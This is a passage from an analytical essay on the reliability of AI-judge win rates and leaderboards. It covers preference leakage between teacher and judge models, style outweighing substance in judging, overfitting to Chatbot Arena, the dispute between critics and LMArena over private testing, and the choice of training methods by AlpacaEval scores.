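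Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40% and therefore its own 60%. Each student's average across the two judges is 50%, and the score is 20%. If both judges gave the same win rates, the score would be zero.

| Teachers and judges | Score with Mistral-7B students | Score with Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
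| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the problem is widespread, but both large effects involve Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may judge answers similarly, in which case each would rate the other's student about as highly as its own. The score also compares two judges without any human votes, so it can't show which of them is wrong.

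For the first pair of teachers and Mistral students, the researchers also varied the connection between teacher and judge:

| Connection | Score |
|---|---|
| The teacher is the judge | 23.6% |
| The teacher learned from the judge's answers, then taught a new student on the same prompts | 19.3% |
| The same, with different prompts | 22.3% |
| The judge is a sibling of the teacher, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o | 8.9% |
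| The judge is from an older series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo for GPT-4o | 2.8% |

The effect was almost as strong after a second generation of training. A developer who tunes a model on another open model's answers may therefore unknowingly pass on a judge's preferences. The low score for the older series is harder to interpret, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro are weaker judges. Random errors pull a judge's win rates toward 50%, which would lower the score even if the judge favored related models just as strongly.

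The score also depended on the training method, falling from 23.6% to 5.2% when the teachers only labelled pairs of existing answers for DPO. Li and colleagues relate this to evidence that training on pairs leads to less memorisation. A simpler explanation is that the teachers wrote none of the text their students learned from in the DPO experiment. When Li and colleagues mixed the teachers' answers with data from people or other models, leakage rose with the teachers' share, with no clear threshold.

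The judges favoured their students without needing to recognise them. When asked to identify their students, they did about as well as guessing or worse, while a small trained classifier told the three students apart 82.4% of the time. Hiding the models' names therefore does not prevent the favouritism. Having another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style reduced the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutral formatting reduced it to 9.8%. The rewriting also made all the answers more alike, which could weaken any judge's preferences.

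In a final test, Li and colleagues took comparisons in which one answer came from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca, and counted how often GPT-4 disagreed with human labels. The rate was 17.8 points higher for errors that favoured the related model than for errors that favoured its opponent. Ordinary length bias may account for some of this difference, since Vicuna's answers are long. Adjusting GPT-4's verdicts with a separate calibration set reduced the difference to 7.3 points, while step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 15.6. The effect on public rankings is less clear. AlpacaEval ranked three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than the Arena did, which could easily be chance.

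### Gains that other tests don't show

A higher win rate might still reflect broader improvement. *Style Outweighs Substance* tested this with 19 benchmarks, which together contain 152,380 questions with known answers. It compared versions of Llama 3 8B, each instruction-tuned on a different data set, before and after DPO. The table gives average accuracy on three groups of tests and the win rate on Arena-Hard.

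| Instruction-tuning data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3% → 12.4% |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0% → 40.8% |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2% → 13.8% |

DPO raised every win rate and lowered every knowledge score. The drops in knowledge are small, but the margins of error are only about half a point. The changes in instruction following are within the margin of error of about 3.5 points. The Magpie model became clearly safer, so its gain wasn't only in style. But its win rate, which more than doubled, didn't show that it had also become slightly worse at factual questions.

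Some of the paper's own results don't fully support its headline finding of no correlation. Among eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench, two collections of tests with answer keys. HELM and LiveBench correlated at 0.94 with each other. Eight models are too few for precise estimates, but Arena-Hard scores seem weakly correlated with scores on the other two.

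The researchers also looked for the cause by asking judges to grade five criteria as well as the overall answer. Across models, the style grade correlated almost perfectly with the overall score, correctness also had a high correlation (0.88), and conciseness hardly correlated at all. The style correlation is weaker evidence of the cause than it seems, because a judge that has decided which answer it prefers may also rate that answer's style more highly.

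For a more direct test, the researchers edited their top-scoring model's answers in one way at a time and had GPT-4o mini judge them. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the score by 13%, compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. For a reader who needs correct information, a false fact is worse than a sarcastic tone. However, GPT-4o mini may not have noticed the errors, and a reasoning model would probably catch more of them.

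In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) varied the training data instead. They tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on the same number of examples, of which 0%, 30% or 70% came from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers with Llama 3.1 8B's on Arena-Hard's prompts.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
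| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while MMLU scores stayed about the same or fell slightly. Singh and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting to the Arena. But training on requests from real users could also have made the model better at handling them, and a multiple-choice test of knowledge like MMLU would not measure that improvement. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test the models on open-ended requests from another source, with a judge that doesn't favor the same kinds of answers as the Arena.

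### The dispute over private testing

Models can also be trained to appeal to human voters. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in the Arena, and it ranked highly. In a statement reproduced on a software developer's blog (Willison, 2025), LMArena said this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. According to The Decoder, the ordinary version did significantly worse.

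Singh and colleagues argue that the Arena's rules encouraged such behaviour. They sampled battles between January and March 2025 and identified 27 unreleased models that Meta had tested shortly before releasing Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Developers could see the scores, release the best version and leave the other scores unpublished. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the expected best score by about 50 points.

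LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that this number depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. LMArena puts the effect at about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each, and expects it to disappear as new votes arrive. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a supporting technical note, adds that the simulation mixes real differences in quality with random error. It argues that only the error is a problem, because a benchmark should help developers find their best model.

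LMArena's figure is plausible for random error alone. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. On average, the highest-rated of 50 identical models would score 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, too high, and somewhat less if some votes are ties. With 1,000 votes, the same calculation gives 25 points.

Singh and colleagues also tested this on the site by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B, under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replies that the confidence intervals overlap, and the gap is only about one standard error, so chance could easily explain it. A developer who can withdraw the lower score still benefits. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1059 and 1097, a gap of just over two standard errors, so part of it may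 reflect a real difference.

The two sides disagree most about what a real difference means. Private testing helps everyone if the version that voters like best is also the most useful. But if it is the version that best suits the Arena's visitors and their questions, choosing it is a mild form of training toward the judge. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site. Collecting new votes removes the random error but not this overfitting, because the new votes come from the same sort of visitor.

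Even 11 points can matter at the top, where the first and fourth models were 10 points apart in the text ranking of 21 August 2026 reported by Mehr News. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes a study in which removing two votes from an older set of 57,477 changed the leader. The researchers searched for the most influential votes, so this is a worst case, but it shows how little can separate neighbouring models.

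The critics and LMArena also disagree about who benefits. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data. That data helps developers prepare, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. LMArena accuses the critics of undercounting open models, whose share it puts at 40.9%. But their figures of 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for fully open-source models add up to 38.6%. LMArena says that any developer may test unreleased models and that larger companies have more to test. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, because several of the critics work at Cohere, which enters models in the Arena, and LMArena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks.

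The Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under the policy of LMArena (2025), a model tested before release has a preliminary score until enough new votes arrive, and a public list names retired models. Arena (2026) also requires developers whose models appear on the site before general release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. The newer rules give most public models roughly equal exposure, whereas the 2025 version showed high-scoring models more often. Developers can still test several versions and withdraw them, with no fixed limit and no requirement to publish every score. Willison had called this the most interesting part of the criticism and complained that LMArena's first reply did not address it.

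### Win rates during development

Researchers also use win rates to design training methods. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) examined more than ten variants of DPO, all claimed by their inventors to improve on the original, and used AlpacaEval 2.0 to choose which parts to combine. The combined method raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 22.9% to 51.7%. Much of the gain is probably specific to AlpacaEval, because the same 805 instructions and the same judge were used both to design the method and to measure the result. Taken literally, the new score would put an 8-billion-parameter model slightly ahead of GPT-4 Turbo and well ahead of Claude 3 Opus.

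Zhao and colleagues included a safeguard against long answers. DPO rewards an answer according to its drift $d_\theta(x,y)$, which is a sum over its tokens. If training makes every token 1.1 times as likely, the drift is 9.5 for a 100-token answer and 28.6 for a 300-token answer, so the same change per token counts for more in a longer answer. Their method divides the drift by the number of tokens, which gives 0.095 in both cases. Models trained this way wrote shorter answers than those trained with ordinary DPO. Controlling for length at evaluation is a second check, but neither step addresses formatting or tone.

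LMArena says its customers use its human preference evaluations to improve their models. It also shares conversations from tests of unreleased models with the companies that made them. This data gives the companies feedback from real users, but it makes a later rise in their LMArena scores weaker evidence that their models have improved in general.

*Style Outweighs Substance* recommends a more general safeguard, which is to report win rates beside results from tests with answer keys. The Olmo 3 report does this with AlpacaEval, so a method that raised the win rate but lowered maths or knowledge scores would be easier to spot. The relationship between training data and judge still needs checking, because about 14% of the fine-tuning examples in the Olmo 3 process come from conversations with ChatGPT, and AlpacaEval's standard judge is GPT-4 Turbo, another OpenAI model. Li and colleagues'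 results suggest that such a small share from a related model would cause only slight leakage, but a second judge from another developer could test this directly.
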